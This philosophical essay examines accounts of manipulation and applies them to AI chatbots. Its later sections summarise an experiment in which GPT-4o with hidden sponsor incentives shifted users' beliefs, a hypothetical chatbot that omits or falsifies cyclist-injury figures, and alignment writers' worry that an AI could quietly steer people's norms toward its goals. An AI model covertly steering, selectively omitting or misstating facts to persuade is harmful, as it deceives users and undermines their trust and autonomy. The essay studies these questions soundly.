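
Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, offer a way to judge how manipulative an influence is. They think an honest influencer gives reasons that he himself considers suitable, intends to provide true and relevant information, and doesn't hide anything that bears on his intentions. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level without explanation fails this standard because it gives customers no reasons, but this seems a very mild kind of manipulation.

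To measure the degree, Dowding and Oprea imagine the influencer disclosing his reasons honestly and in full. They ask how embarrassed he would be and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing them. The cafeteria could comfortably announce that people tend to take food at eye level and that it wants them to eat well. A supermarket would be less willing to announce that it sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder. A political party would be very reluctant to admit that it had redrawn electoral districts to secure its own seats.

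Some influences work even on people who know about them, so a simpler test of whether the influence would still work after disclosure isn't enough. Dowding and Oprea discuss a Twitter user who knows that an algorithm promotes posts that provoke her emotions, and who is drawn to them anyway. Her knowledge doesn't make the algorithm any less manipulative. Dowding and Oprea also deny that an attempt stops being manipulative because the target sees through it.

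Their own test has two weaknesses. Embarrassment depends on the influencer's character, and a shameless influencer might admit to anything. The target's reaction depends partly on whether she likes the influencer's aim. The woman who gave up martinis might thank her friends for the articles, while someone who wanted to drink might be furious about them.

For beliefs, a better test may be whether the disclosure would give the person a reason to trust the message less. The cafeteria's announcement gives no reason to think less of the salad, but learning that a construction firm shaped an answer about roundabouts is a reason to check that answer. Experiments on labels and warnings can test whether people actually discount what they hear in such cases.

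### Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure

A teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides neither the nagging nor what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example, and one of adolescents who openly press a friend to smoke, against both versions of the hidden-influence view. Whitfield's appeal to deniability doesn't obviously help, because nagging works even when nobody could deny its purpose. Michael Klenk also argues that manipulation can be open.

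Cohen gives more cases. A mother asks how her daughter can do this to her after the hardship of raising her, when "this" is a minor matter in the daughter's own life. The daughter sees through the tactic, but it works anyway. In another, a couple are discussing whether to go camping when one of them calls out to ask the children who wants to go. The children cheer, and the other parent gives in to avoid disappointing them.

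According to Susser and colleagues, someone who knows that another person is guilt-tripping or tempting her is still the author of her decision. If she can't resist, the other person has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has merely acted on bad reasons. Bělohrad argues similarly about Joel Rudinow's case of a wife who openly uses seduction to keep her husband at home. Bělohrad writes that she can be open about it only because she is certain that her husband can't resist, though he grants that this may be neither coercion nor manipulation.

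Cohen has several arguments against treating open manipulation as coercion. Coercion normally excuses people, but nobody would excuse an adulterer because someone had openly seduced him. Drug companies often send attractive sales representatives to charm doctors into prescribing their products. The doctors know what is going on, and it would be absurd to say the companies coerce them. Openness also usually gives people more control over their response, so if an open guilt trip were coercive, a concealed one would be even more so.

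These arguments do not answer the other half of Susser and colleagues' reply, that the daughter gave in for a bad reason. That may be true, but it describes only the daughter. Her mother deliberately made her feel guilty and relied on that guilt instead of giving her a good reason, and people ordinarily call that manipulation. The better conclusion is that manipulators often need to hide their influence but can sometimes manipulate people openly.

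### Manipulation as pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King can explain these cases more easily. They place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that resisting is unreasonably hard. The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor falls in between, as do people who give in to nagging or sulking, which make it somewhat unpleasant to refuse.

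The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who discuss manipulative pressure consider it only one form of manipulation. A swindler can manipulate investors with a forged prospectus without pressuring them. Rudinow therefore proposed that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. In his view, pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at such a weakness.

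The pressure account is less useful for explaining influence on beliefs, since people can't normally believe something just to end an unpleasant situation. The patient takes the drug, but he is not convinced that it is the best course. Parents who buy the phone to stop the nagging need not believe that buying it is a good idea.

Pressure can influence a belief indirectly, by making someone too tired to look for counterevidence, or directly, as when a guilt trip convinces a daughter that she is selfish. But pressure on beliefs works best on people who notice the pressure but not its effect. A woman who noticed that she believed something only because her brother kept repeating it would have a reason to doubt it. Open pressure is therefore a strong objection to hidden influence as a general definition of manipulation, but a weaker one when the target is a belief.

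The reflection test also has difficulty with nagging, because the person who gives in usually has plenty of time to think and other people to consult. The parents can discuss the phone with each other every evening for a month. Nagging may make them less willing to use that opportunity, but they still have it. Guilt trips are similar. The daughter can ask a friend whether her mother is being fair, but the answer may not make her feel less guilty.

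The reflection and discussion test handles peer pressure and emotional blackmail better than the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A teenager whose friends all urge him to smoke has no independent discussion partner among the people he would normally talk to, and he isn't free to disagree because he may lose their friendship. On the hidden-influence view, this pressure isn't manipulation because it is open.

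### An experiment on chatbots with hidden incentives

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots with secret aims can move people's beliefs. The study accompanies their taxonomy of manipulation, PUPPET, and had 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question about a subject such as money, health, privacy or relationships, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns, and then rated the belief again.

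The researchers assigned participants to six conditions. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive (such as to steer the user towards sponsored products), a prosocial hidden incentive (such as to point out cheaper alternatives), or no hidden incentive. In each case, one version of the chatbot received personal information about the user and the other did not.

| Chatbot's hidden incentive | Average shift without personal information | Average shift with personal information |
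|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| None | 3.45 | −0.50 |

The harmful incentives moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction. Personal information made no significant difference. Across all four hidden-incentive conditions, Shen and colleagues report an average shift of 5.83 points, compared with 1.44 without an incentive. This difference was statistically significant but small (standardised effect of 0.20).

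The combined figure of about 5.8 doesn't quite fit the separate averages. The groups were of similar size, so the four averages should combine to about 4.2. They combine to about 5.8 only if the two prosocial averages are positive, so the researchers may have scored the direction of those shifts differently in different analyses. It's therefore unclear whether the prosocial chatbots moved people slightly in the intended direction or slightly away from it, though this doesn't affect the finding about harmful incentives.

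The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim can change people's beliefs in a short conversation. It doesn't show that hiding the aim caused the change, because no chatbot disclosed its incentive. The incentive also changed the advice, which might have been just as persuasive from a chatbot that admitted its aim. Hiding alone can't explain the results, since the prosocial incentives were hidden too. Shen and colleagues suggest that many participants already leaned towards the prosocial position and had less room to move.

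Participants could question the chatbot throughout, but they could discuss the matter with no one else, and they gave their second rating straight after the conversation. A real opportunity to reflect includes time and an independent discussion partner, so they had very little opportunity. The study also relied on self-reported beliefs, a single session and questions with fairly low stakes.

### Dana's sponsor and Dana's flatterer

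Susser and colleagues would object to version (d) because Dana reasonably assumes that nobody with a stake in the answer arranged it, when in fact the construction firm did. On the views of Bělohrad and Whitfield, the firm manipulates her by passing off its sales effort as neutral help. The firm would also do badly on the disclosure test, because it would have to admit that it put the injured cyclists last to make the scheme look better. The firm plainly intends to influence her, so this verdict does not depend on whether the chatbot has intentions of its own.

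Dana also ends up convinced in version (a), where she hears the same facts without a sponsor, so the firm's wording in version (d) may have made no difference to her. If so, Susser and colleagues would have to call (d) a failed attempt at manipulation, while Bělohrad could still call it manipulation. The pressure account gives no reason to object to (d), because nobody is pressing her.

Version (e) is harder because the chatbot praises and urges Dana openly. She may not notice how much the praise affects her, and a defender of the hidden-influence view could say this makes the influence hidden. But in the reply about cigarette packets, a rough understanding was enough, and most people have a rough understanding of flattery, so this defence conflicts with that reply. The verdict would change if the developer had designed the chatbot to flatter people for profit and concealed this from them,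 but version (e) includes no such detail.

On the pressure account, the repeated urging is manipulative, but only mildly, because Dana can close the window and the chatbot can't make her life difficult the way an offended doctor or a sulking friend could. The praise adds a little pressure, because if she changes her mind she has to give up the compliment to her good sense. But (e) still passes the reflection test, since she can talk to neighbours who have no reason to flatter her.

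## The view that manipulation lies in the reasons a person is given

Several philosophers believe that manipulation depends on the quality of a person's reasons, such as Dana's reasons for thinking the roundabout safer. That quality has little to do with hidden influence or pressure. The philosophers disagree about how manipulation depends on it. One view is that the manipulator tries to give people faulty beliefs or feelings, another is that he interferes with the way they respond to reasons, and a third is that he doesn't care whether they see any reasons.

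### Manipulation as trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulating someone to adjusting levers in her mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the facts. On his view, now known as the trickery account, manipulating someone means trying to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from those ideals. Iago manipulates Othello in this way by getting him to believe falsely that Desdemona is unfaithful and to feel a jealousy that would be appropriate only if she were.

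On Noggle's trickery account, one ideal for belief is that a person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. A true but irrelevant remark can therefore be manipulative, and so can deliberate silence about something relevant. His example is a charity that collects money for a good cause but doesn't mention that a very high percentage goes on overheads, including large salaries for its administrators.

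The account also covers some of the open pressure that is a problem for the hidden-influence view. For example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and when it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks. She knows what he wants, and he hopes her sympathy will make her give his preference more weight than it deserves.

The relevant ideals are the manipulator's own. Klenk notes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that this preserves a parallel with lying, which depends on what the speaker believes to be true. A man who frightens his sister about a vaccine because he believes it is dangerous may be wrong, but he isn't manipulating her.

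Other philosophers hold similar views. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Klenk reports that Anne Barnhill ties manipulation to harm to the target's interests. Noggle has since developed his view into what he calls the mistake account, which he defended in a 2025 book. On this account, a manipulator gets someone to make a mistake, which can be a faulty belief or feeling, or a failure to do what the person thinks best. This helps the account explain peer pressure, since a teenager who smokes to please his friends may know that he is making a mistake.

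The main difficulty is that manipulators often don't want anyone to make a mistake. Klenk, like Dowding and Oprea, thinks a school cafeteria manager manipulates pupils when he displays healthy food prominently. But the manager wants the pupils to eat well, so it is hard to say what fault he is trying to produce. He may know that they will choose for a poor reason, but that is at most a side effect of his plan.

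The closest parallel for beliefs is a bad argument for a true conclusion. In another of Klenk's examples, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, but the only information Bart will trust favours Donald Trump. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. On the trickery account, this is manipulation because Kelly is trying to give Bart a belief that Kelly himself considers badly grounded. Klenk isn't sure that it is, but it seems to be manipulation, because Kelly has given Bart no reason to think Biden is the better candidate.

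### Manipulating people with good arguments

A second approach focuses on how the manipulator affects a person's response to reasons. In the usual version, the manipulator bypasses or subverts the person's rational capacities. Gorin takes these to include the abilities to revise beliefs logically, adjust to new information and act on one's own judgment. Gorin argues that a manipulator can leave all of them intact.

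Manipulation can work without bypassing a person's reasoning. Gorin imagines Jones, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture at public appearances to win over religious conservatives. His plan works only because the voters draw a conclusion from what they hear.

One could reply that Jones subverts the voters' reasoning instead. Gorin considers several things this might mean, including creating a state of mind that hinders clear thinking, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment can exploit a bias she already has, without creating such a state, by telling her how many patients die instead of how many survive.

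Subverting people's reasoning could also mean stopping it from serving their own ends. But a doctor could use the same framing to help a severely depressed patient reach the decision that fits her considered judgment, and Gorin thinks this is still manipulation. Finally, subverting people's reasoning could mean steering them away from what they really have good reason to believe or do.

Gorin has two cases against this last version. In the first, a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie. To win her trust, he first spends two months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. In the second, a candidate named Green cares only about global warming but knows that she can't win on it. She consults polling experts, adopts the most popular policies on everything else, argues well for them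 and wins. She then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones. The woman and Green's voters all respond properly to good reasons, but Gorin thinks they were still manipulated.

Gorin directs these cases against Noggle and Mills too, but they weaken the trickery account less than he suggests. The man wants his friend to believe that he is being honest with her, and while he is planning the lie he knows that he isn't. Green wants voters to misunderstand her priorities. Both are trying to produce a false belief, although about themselves rather than the matters they argue over.

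The cases are a more serious problem for the reflection test. The friend can think about each piece of advice for as long as she likes and discuss it with anyone, and she will find it sound. The more carefully she checks, the more she will trust him. Reflection may expose the flaws in a bad argument, but it seldom reveals why a speaker chose a good one. So a chance to reflect isn't enough to prevent manipulation, even for someone who uses it well.

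Massimo Renzo's idea that manipulators exploit people's capacity to respond to reasons fits Gorin's cases better than the idea that they bypass or subvert it. But honest persuaders rely on the same capacity, so Renzo's idea can separate manipulation from honest persuasion only with an account of what makes relying on it exploitative.

### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Mills also observed that a manipulator treats reasons as tools and judges them by whether they work. Gorin points out that this is hard to reconcile with Mills's definition, because a good reason may work better than a bad one, and someone who cares only about results will then use the good one.

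Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, builds a definition on the manipulator's attitude. On this indifference account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true. His best example is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but notices that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, but only because those arguments are effective, and the voters elect her.

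The second condition concerns the method, not whether the person has reasons. The cafeteria manager cares about the pupils' health, but he would be just as happy with a method that taught them nothing about it. Conversely, a marketer can put up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine without manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care about its readers' welfare.

The indifference account correctly classifies one case that the strict reflection test got wrong. The passenger who warns of a crash wants the driver to see the danger, so she isn't manipulating him. Klenk similarly argues against Sunstein that people often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings they haven't reflected on.

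In the later paper, Klenk restates the account as two requirements that influence must meet to avoid being manipulative. First, the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Second, the method does reveal reasons. Taken literally, the second requirement is too strict, because it implies that a conscientious teacher manipulates her class if her proof merely confuses them. The first requirement is closer to the original idea.

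The main objection to the account is that it covers too much. Many sellers don't care whether customers see good reasons to buy, and Klenk accepts that these sellers act manipulatively. He also thinks that lovers may manipulate each other legitimately. These views are consistent because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, but anyone who wants to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence will need a second theory of which manipulation is objectionable.

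### Anna, Bob and the facts left out

A persuader who tells only one side of the truth is a harder case, because she may believe her conclusion, offer only good reasons for it and want the other person to appreciate them. In Breakey (2023), *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She accepts that they are true but deliberately avoids mentioning them because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion.

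Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and that reason supports it.
3. She knows of some accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out, because she is worried that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave out such things.

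Anna's behaviour is rational in that she gives Bob sound arguments for a conclusion she thinks any informed and careful person would accept. Breakey still counts it as manipulation because Anna predicts how Bob will reason and uses that prediction to control what he knows, without his noticing.

This verdict is hard to reach on the other accounts. The fundraisers in Noggle's example presumably know that donors would be right to care about overheads, whereas Anna thinks Bob would be wrong to care about the facts she omits. By her own standards, which are the ones that count, she is moving his beliefs towards the ideal. On the trickery account, she manipulates Bob only if she also wants him to believe, falsely, that she has told him everything he would consider relevant.

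Klenk's 2021 definition has a similar gap. It mentions reasons for the belief the influencer wants to produce, and Anna is eager for Bob to see those reasons. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk also describes manipulators as not caring whether their influence helps people assess their situation adequately. This description might cover Anna, though she would insist that she is trying to give Bob a correct assessment.

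Breakey gives three reasons, all based on Bob's autonomy, for thinking that Anna wrongs him. First, Bob hasn't consented to the omission. Second, people who argue for a view usually present themselves as frank and well informed, because this makes them more convincing, and Bob naturally wants to decide on all the evidence he would judge relevant. Third, Anna's strategy wouldn't work if she told him about it.

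Anna also fails to respect Bob as a thinker. She could give him the facts and argue with him about what they show, but she assumes he would get it wrong and puts her judgment in place of his. Finally, Bob's beliefs guide how he lives, and how he lives is for him to decide, even if Anna reasons better.

Anna may also be mistaken. People tend to overestimate their own rationality, and by withholding the facts she loses the chance to learn that Bob was right to worry about them. Even if she is right, Bob hasn't heard the evidence against his new belief, and if he comes across it later, he may drop the belief and stop trusting Anna.

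The fifth condition exempts many ordinary omissions where the listener has fair warning that he may need to look elsewhere for information. Jurors know that courts keep some facts from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. People expect salespeople and politicians to present one side. Nobody can expect help from an opponent in an openly hostile quarrel, and someone who consults a scientist can hardly expect her to bring up conspiracy theories.

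Breakey also accepts lack of time as an excuse for leaving things out. Anna may put her most important arguments first and never reach the rest. But that excuse no longer applies when the conversation is long or repeated, and it doesn't cover someone who puts a fact in the fine print so that nobody will notice it.

Often it isn't clear what a listener should expect. Newspaper columnists with known political leanings sometimes treat the other side fairly. A patient may expect her doctor to focus on medical science, but also to mention anything she would find relevant to her decision. Someone whose best friend sells cars may expect the friend to be frank. Breakey thinks rational manipulation remains possible in all these cases, because the listener has no compelling reason to expect omissions.

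The philosopher Stephen John defends some omissions that Breakey would condemn. John argues that climate scientists shouldn't always be open about how science works, because most people have an idealised picture of it. They would take normal practices, such as excluding some data sets, as a sign that something was wrong and doubt a true conclusion. John concedes that concealment could reinforce this false picture. Breakey objects that John is recommending rational manipulation by a whole system of experts. Breakey accepts that the consequences might justify it in a rare and urgent case, as they might justify other violations of a person's rights, but not in ordinary life.

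### Would discussion reveal the omission?

Bob can reflect on Anna's arguments for a month and still not discover a fact she left out. A defender of the reflection test would answer that the test also requires a chance to discuss. If Bob talks to his sister, who is a nurse, she may bring up the facts Anna left out.

This is the best reply available, and it works well for facts that many people know. But it depends on people having learned different things. Suppose each of ten neighbours has a 10 per cent chance of knowing some fact. If they learned about the subject independently, the chance that at least one of them knows it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten rely on the same newspaper or chatbot, so that either all of them know the fact or none does, the chance is still 10 per cent, and discussion doesn't raise it.

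Discussion also fails when only the persuader has the information, as with a company that has never published an unfavourable study. It can fail among people who already agree, because they have little reason to bring up contrary evidence. Breakey notes that rational manipulation may be easier in such groups, where the conversation seems cooperative, and that this manipulation can make groups more extreme.

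Bob may also never start the discussion, because he believes he has heard the whole case. Breakey considers the objection that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked further. He answers that Bob "doesn't know what he doesn't know". Breakey thinks rational manipulation, like lying, is wrong even though the victim could search out the truth. He makes an exception where Anna knows that Bob already has the facts, since Bob can then raise them himself.

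The comparison with lying limits the reply even when discussion works. If Bob's sister supplies the missing facts, she repairs the damage, but Anna still tried to keep those facts from him. Opportunities for discussion make one-sided truth less dangerous, but not legitimate.

### Can something without intentions manipulate?

Anna chooses deliberately, and it is unclear whether a chatbot ever does. Noggle's account requires an attempt to lead someone astray, so a system without intentions can't manipulate anyone, although the people who build or sponsor it can. Breakey's conditions imply the same, because they require an aim, a sincere belief and a deliberate omission.

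Klenk's 2021 definition also requires an aim, but he allows that the manipulator may be indifferent without being conscious of it. His later version is easier to apply to software, because the main requirement for non-manipulative influence is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Klenk suggests that researchers could assess manipulation with causal models of such choices. For instance, they could check whether a chatbot trained to win agreement uses a misleading argument as readily as a sound one when both are equally persuasive. If it does, it behaves as an indifferent person would, whether or not it has mental states.

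Other philosophers leave intentions out of their account of manipulation altogether. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post that summarises the 2022 chapter *Manipulative Machines*, imagines an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest interesting videos and advertisements, with interest measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows users far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and people who find the videos repulsive watch them. The engineer did not foresee this, but it is still tempting to say that the algorithm manipulated at least the users who were repelled.

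Simply removing intent from the definition would cover too much. In another of the post's examples, Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but nobody would call this manipulation. The chapter's solution is to require two things:

1. The feature or behaviour tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
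2. That tendency is part of the explanation for why the feature or behaviour is there.

The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The stranger's appearance, by contrast, is not explained by its effect on Daniel. On this view, the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and the company is responsible for taking precautions before releasing it.

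The second condition is a good substitute for intent, though it may be too broad. Babies probably cry partly because crying gets adults to respond before they have thought about it, and few people would call a newborn manipulative. The first condition, that the influence bypasses reasoning, has the weakness Gorin identified. Training could lead a chatbot to give accurate but one-sided arguments because they win people over, and those arguments would work through people's reasoning. When the target is a belief, it would be better to keep the second condition and replace the first with a requirement that the influence leaves people with a distorted picture of the evidence.

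Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, another chapter from 2022, focuses on the victim's behaviour. Klenk distinguishes manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour, and defines it as behaviour that an injustice explains "in the relevant sense". Since technology can enable injustice, he concludes that it can manipulate people. His definition depends heavily on what the relevant sense is, because a man who walks to work after a thief takes his bicycle also acts because of an injustice, but nobody has manipulated him.

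### Dana's missing figure and Dana's false one

In version (b), the chatbot leaves out the rise in injuries to cyclists. Suppose first that a council engineer had left out this figure when talking to Dana, because he feared it would put her off a good scheme. He would have treated her as Anna treated Bob. Dana asked a factual question and had no compelling reason to expect advocacy, so all five of Breakey's conditions hold. On Noggle's account, the verdict depends on whether the engineer considered the figure relevant. He could hardly deny that he did, since Dana asked about safety, so his excuse is weaker than Anna's.

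Whether the chatbot manipulated Dana depends on why it left out the figure. If its developer trained it on users' approval, and one-sided answers won more approval because they were more convincing, then it left the figure out partly because of the effect on people like Dana. That is close enough to the engineer's behaviour to count as manipulation. If the training data didn't include the figure, the answer is incomplete but not manipulative. Dana can't tell from the conversation which of these happened. Either way, she doesn't know the best argument against her conclusion and may abandon that conclusion when a cyclist mentions the injuries.

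In version (c), the chatbot falsely tells her that injuries to cyclists fell. A person who said this knowing it was false would be manipulating her on the trickery account, and Mills would say he was passing off a bad reason as a good one. Someone who said it without caring whether it was true would be manipulating her on Klenk's account. Someone who had honestly misread a table would only be mistaken. Whether the chatbot is manipulating her likewise depends on whether its false claim is a random error or a result of training that favoured whatever convinced people.

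The chatbot's invitation to question its answer and ask for sources doesn't change this verdict. The invitation may even make the false claim more convincing, because a willingness to be checked looks like honesty, as the man in Gorin's example understood. Dana benefits from the invitation only if she takes it up and the sources lead her to the true figures. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

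## The view that manipulation and explanation have no sharp boundary

Each account so far gets some case wrong. Nagging is manipulative but not hidden, a swindler can manipulate investors without pressuring them, and a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level isn't trying to make anyone err. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will cover every case. Some AI researchers have reached a similar view while asking how to build a system that informs people without manipulating them.

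### A cluster of features

In 1995 Felicia Ackerman argued that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connected manipulation with deception, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, interference with rational deliberation and appeals to non-rational impulses. She thought that no single one of these features is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative.

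Cohen (2025) turned this idea into a book-length theory. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble one another as members of a family do, without all sharing one feature. A chapter called *Manipulation: The Anatomy* lists ten criteria:

1. the kind of intention behind the influence
2. the intensity of that intention
3. whether the influencer gets into the other person's head
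4. whether he exploits a psychological vulnerability
5. whether he bypasses or subverts her rational control
6. how far the influence is from being transparent
7. its effect on her
8. whether he acts for his own sake
9. whether he makes her a pawn in a larger plan
10. how little people would expect such influence in the situation

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen says that people recognise manipulation through a metaphor he calls "mechanification", in which one person operates another like a machine. The more features of this metaphor an influence has, the closer it is to a clear case of manipulation. Cohen also doubts that anyone can separate argument from other ways people influence each other. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sarcastic remark, depending on how the speaker says it. He says that mixtures of argument and other influence are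 usually unremarkable, but that as they gradually change, people at some point begin to see manipulation.

In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen argues against definitions of manipulation with a series of counterexamples. In one pair, David hopes that Dina will go to a party because her friend might then come too. In the first version, Dina asks his opinion, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there. In the second, he approaches her with the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen considers only the second manipulative, although the advice is equally good and David's motive is the same. He concludes that people need a sense of what manipulation is before they can apply a definition based on reasons and motives.

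The trickery account can explain this pair, since in the second version David lets Dina think that he may want her company. Daphne's case is harder to explain this way. She wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, but Gabby has no preference between them. Daphne gives her good arguments for B, later for C, and finally for D, and Gabby never notices the plan. Daphne seems to manipulate Gabby even if Gabby never thinks about Daphne's motives, so a false belief about why Daphne is advising her may not explain the case.

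Cohen's list doesn't include a lack of opportunity to reflect. It would fit mainly under the fifth criterion, because someone with no time to think has less rational control, and sometimes under the sixth, because people can't reflect on a source they don't know about. It would also be only one of several considerations. Gabby has plenty of time to reflect between Daphne's arguments. In another of Cohen's examples, a man can't make up his mind although one option is clearly best by his own standards, and a well-meaning friend rushes and badgers him until he shouts that he will take it. Cohen counts both Daphne and the friend as manipulators, although only the friend takes away time to think.

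The weakness of the cluster account is that it settles few disputes, because Cohen leaves it to perception which combinations of criteria qualify. Two people who see a case differently can use his list to find out what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

### Armstrong's argument from explanation

Stuart Armstrong works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. He came to the question by asking whether developers could specify "manipulation" for an AI without first specifying human values as a whole. His argument has five steps:

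1. Almost any AI has a motive to influence people. It may need them to do something, or its goal may include their state of mind, as when a friendly system wants them to be happy. So developers can't prevent manipulation by removing the motive.
2. They therefore need a rule that forbids manipulation and permits explanation.
3. The rule can't identify manipulation by its methods. Someone who explains a difficult subject simplifies it, leaves out details (including some that are arguably relevant) and stresses whatever helps the listener. A clever manipulator does the same.
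4. Requiring truthfulness isn't enough. A speaker can manipulate people with true statements alone, or even with the whole truth in a carefully chosen order.
5. The only remaining difference is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. But understanding is hard to measure, and an AI that developers reward for producing it is aiming at a chosen state of mind, as a manipulator does.

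Cohen gives a good example of the fourth step. A speaker reports a blunder to a man who will immediately suspect a particular colleague, and names the real culprit only a few sentences later. By then the man is furious with the colleague, and the truth doesn't fully calm him.

Armstrong later added that explanations change values as well as beliefs. He thinks greater understanding tends to make people more individualistic and less respectful of traditional practices and group identities. He welcomes these changes but accepts that people with different values could object to them, as some religious groups object to secular schools. On this view, calling a school's teaching "explanation" rather than "indoctrination" already relies on some values.

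Armstrong concludes that there is no boundary between explanation and manipulation, though explanation differs from *extreme* manipulation. Developers could still ban particular practices, and an AI whose values were close to people's would have less need to manipulate them.

The fifth step is the least convincing. One commenter asked whether a teacher who wants her students to understand something is therefore manipulating them. She does aim at a state of mind, but she wants them to believe whatever is true about the subject, so if she discovered that she was wrong, she would want them to believe something else. A salesman who wants customers to believe that his car is reliable wants them to believe it whether or not it is true. The point about values is harder to answer, because even an honest teacher has to decide which truths are worth a student's time.

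The person whose question prompted Armstrong's argument replied that the failure of simple definitions doesn't show that no definition exists. He claimed only that a definition plausibly exists, and allowed that it might be too complex to grasp or that the word might cover several conflicting ideas.

He also gave a numerical example showing that a better understanding doesn't rule out manipulation. Suppose a gambler believes that machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both, but she correctly prefers B. An adviser shows her a long run of genuine results from B. She learns that B pays about 2/3, still believes that A pays 1, and switches to A. Her beliefs are more accurate, since the combined error in her two estimates has fallen from about 1.8 to 0.5, but she earns an average of 1/6 less per play than she did on B. If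 the adviser intended this, it seems right to call it manipulation. The adviser's evidence was also true but one-sided, which she could discover by trying machine A for a while.

Another commenter suggested defining what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Computer security specialists often consider it safer to block everything except an approved list than to allow everything except a banned list. An AI could, for example, choose facts by how useful they would be to the listener, given her beliefs and preferences, and would not have to try to produce any particular state of mind in her. Armstrong answered that he thought explanation could be defined, but was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could.

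Usefulness is also an imperfect standard. A true fact that only makes someone sad isn't useful to her, but telling her isn't obviously manipulative. If the AI relies on the listener's own estimate of usefulness, it may also miss the gambler's problem, because the gambler thinks more results from B can only help. Still, omissions from a list of approved explanations are less dangerous than omissions from a list of banned tactics. People merely have to do without a harmless kind of explanation that developers forgot to approve, whereas an AI may use a manipulative tactic they forgot to ban.

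### Byrnes's search for a precise concept

Steven Byrnes returned to the problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He works on the safety of possible future AI systems that would learn and form motives somewhat as human brains do. He wanted a concept of manipulation precise enough that such a system could not find a way around it, and he calls this the "True Name" of manipulation.

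Byrnes argues that the difficulty arises because the everyday concept of manipulation depends on mistaken intuitions about free will. Suppose Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace the action back to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. This assumes that a will has no causes of its own, but everyone's desires have causes. Byrnes expects that an AI that could predict people very well would have less and less use for the idea that they act from their own will.

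He also thinks that the word "manipulation" partly expresses disapproval. People who are good at influencing others tend to describe what they do as advising or inspiring people. An AI with a strong goal might similarly shift people's norms gradually towards that goal while regarding its influence as helpful advice.

Byrnes considers several ways to replace the everyday concept of manipulation. One is to compare what a person wants after talking to the AI with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. This would penalise honest information too, since true facts also change what people want. Another is to ask what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good circumstances. The AI would manipulate her if it pushed her away from that conclusion, and counsel her if it pushed her towards it.

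This second proposal resembles Fishkin's definition, and Byrnes thinks it is worth considering. But he is not sure that unlimited reflection has a definite result, or that it would lead everyone to true beliefs. He suspects that someone who reflected forever might go mad. He also doesn't know how developers could train an AI to care about something so abstract.

A third proposal is an AI that has no preference about what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well. However, he wants AI to explain difficult new ideas, and he doubts it could do so without caring whether people understood. It would have to notice where someone was confused and look for ways to clear up the confusion. A system could in principle care that she understands the evidence without favouring a conclusion, but Byrnes points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, so efforts to change her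 beliefs will also affect her desires.

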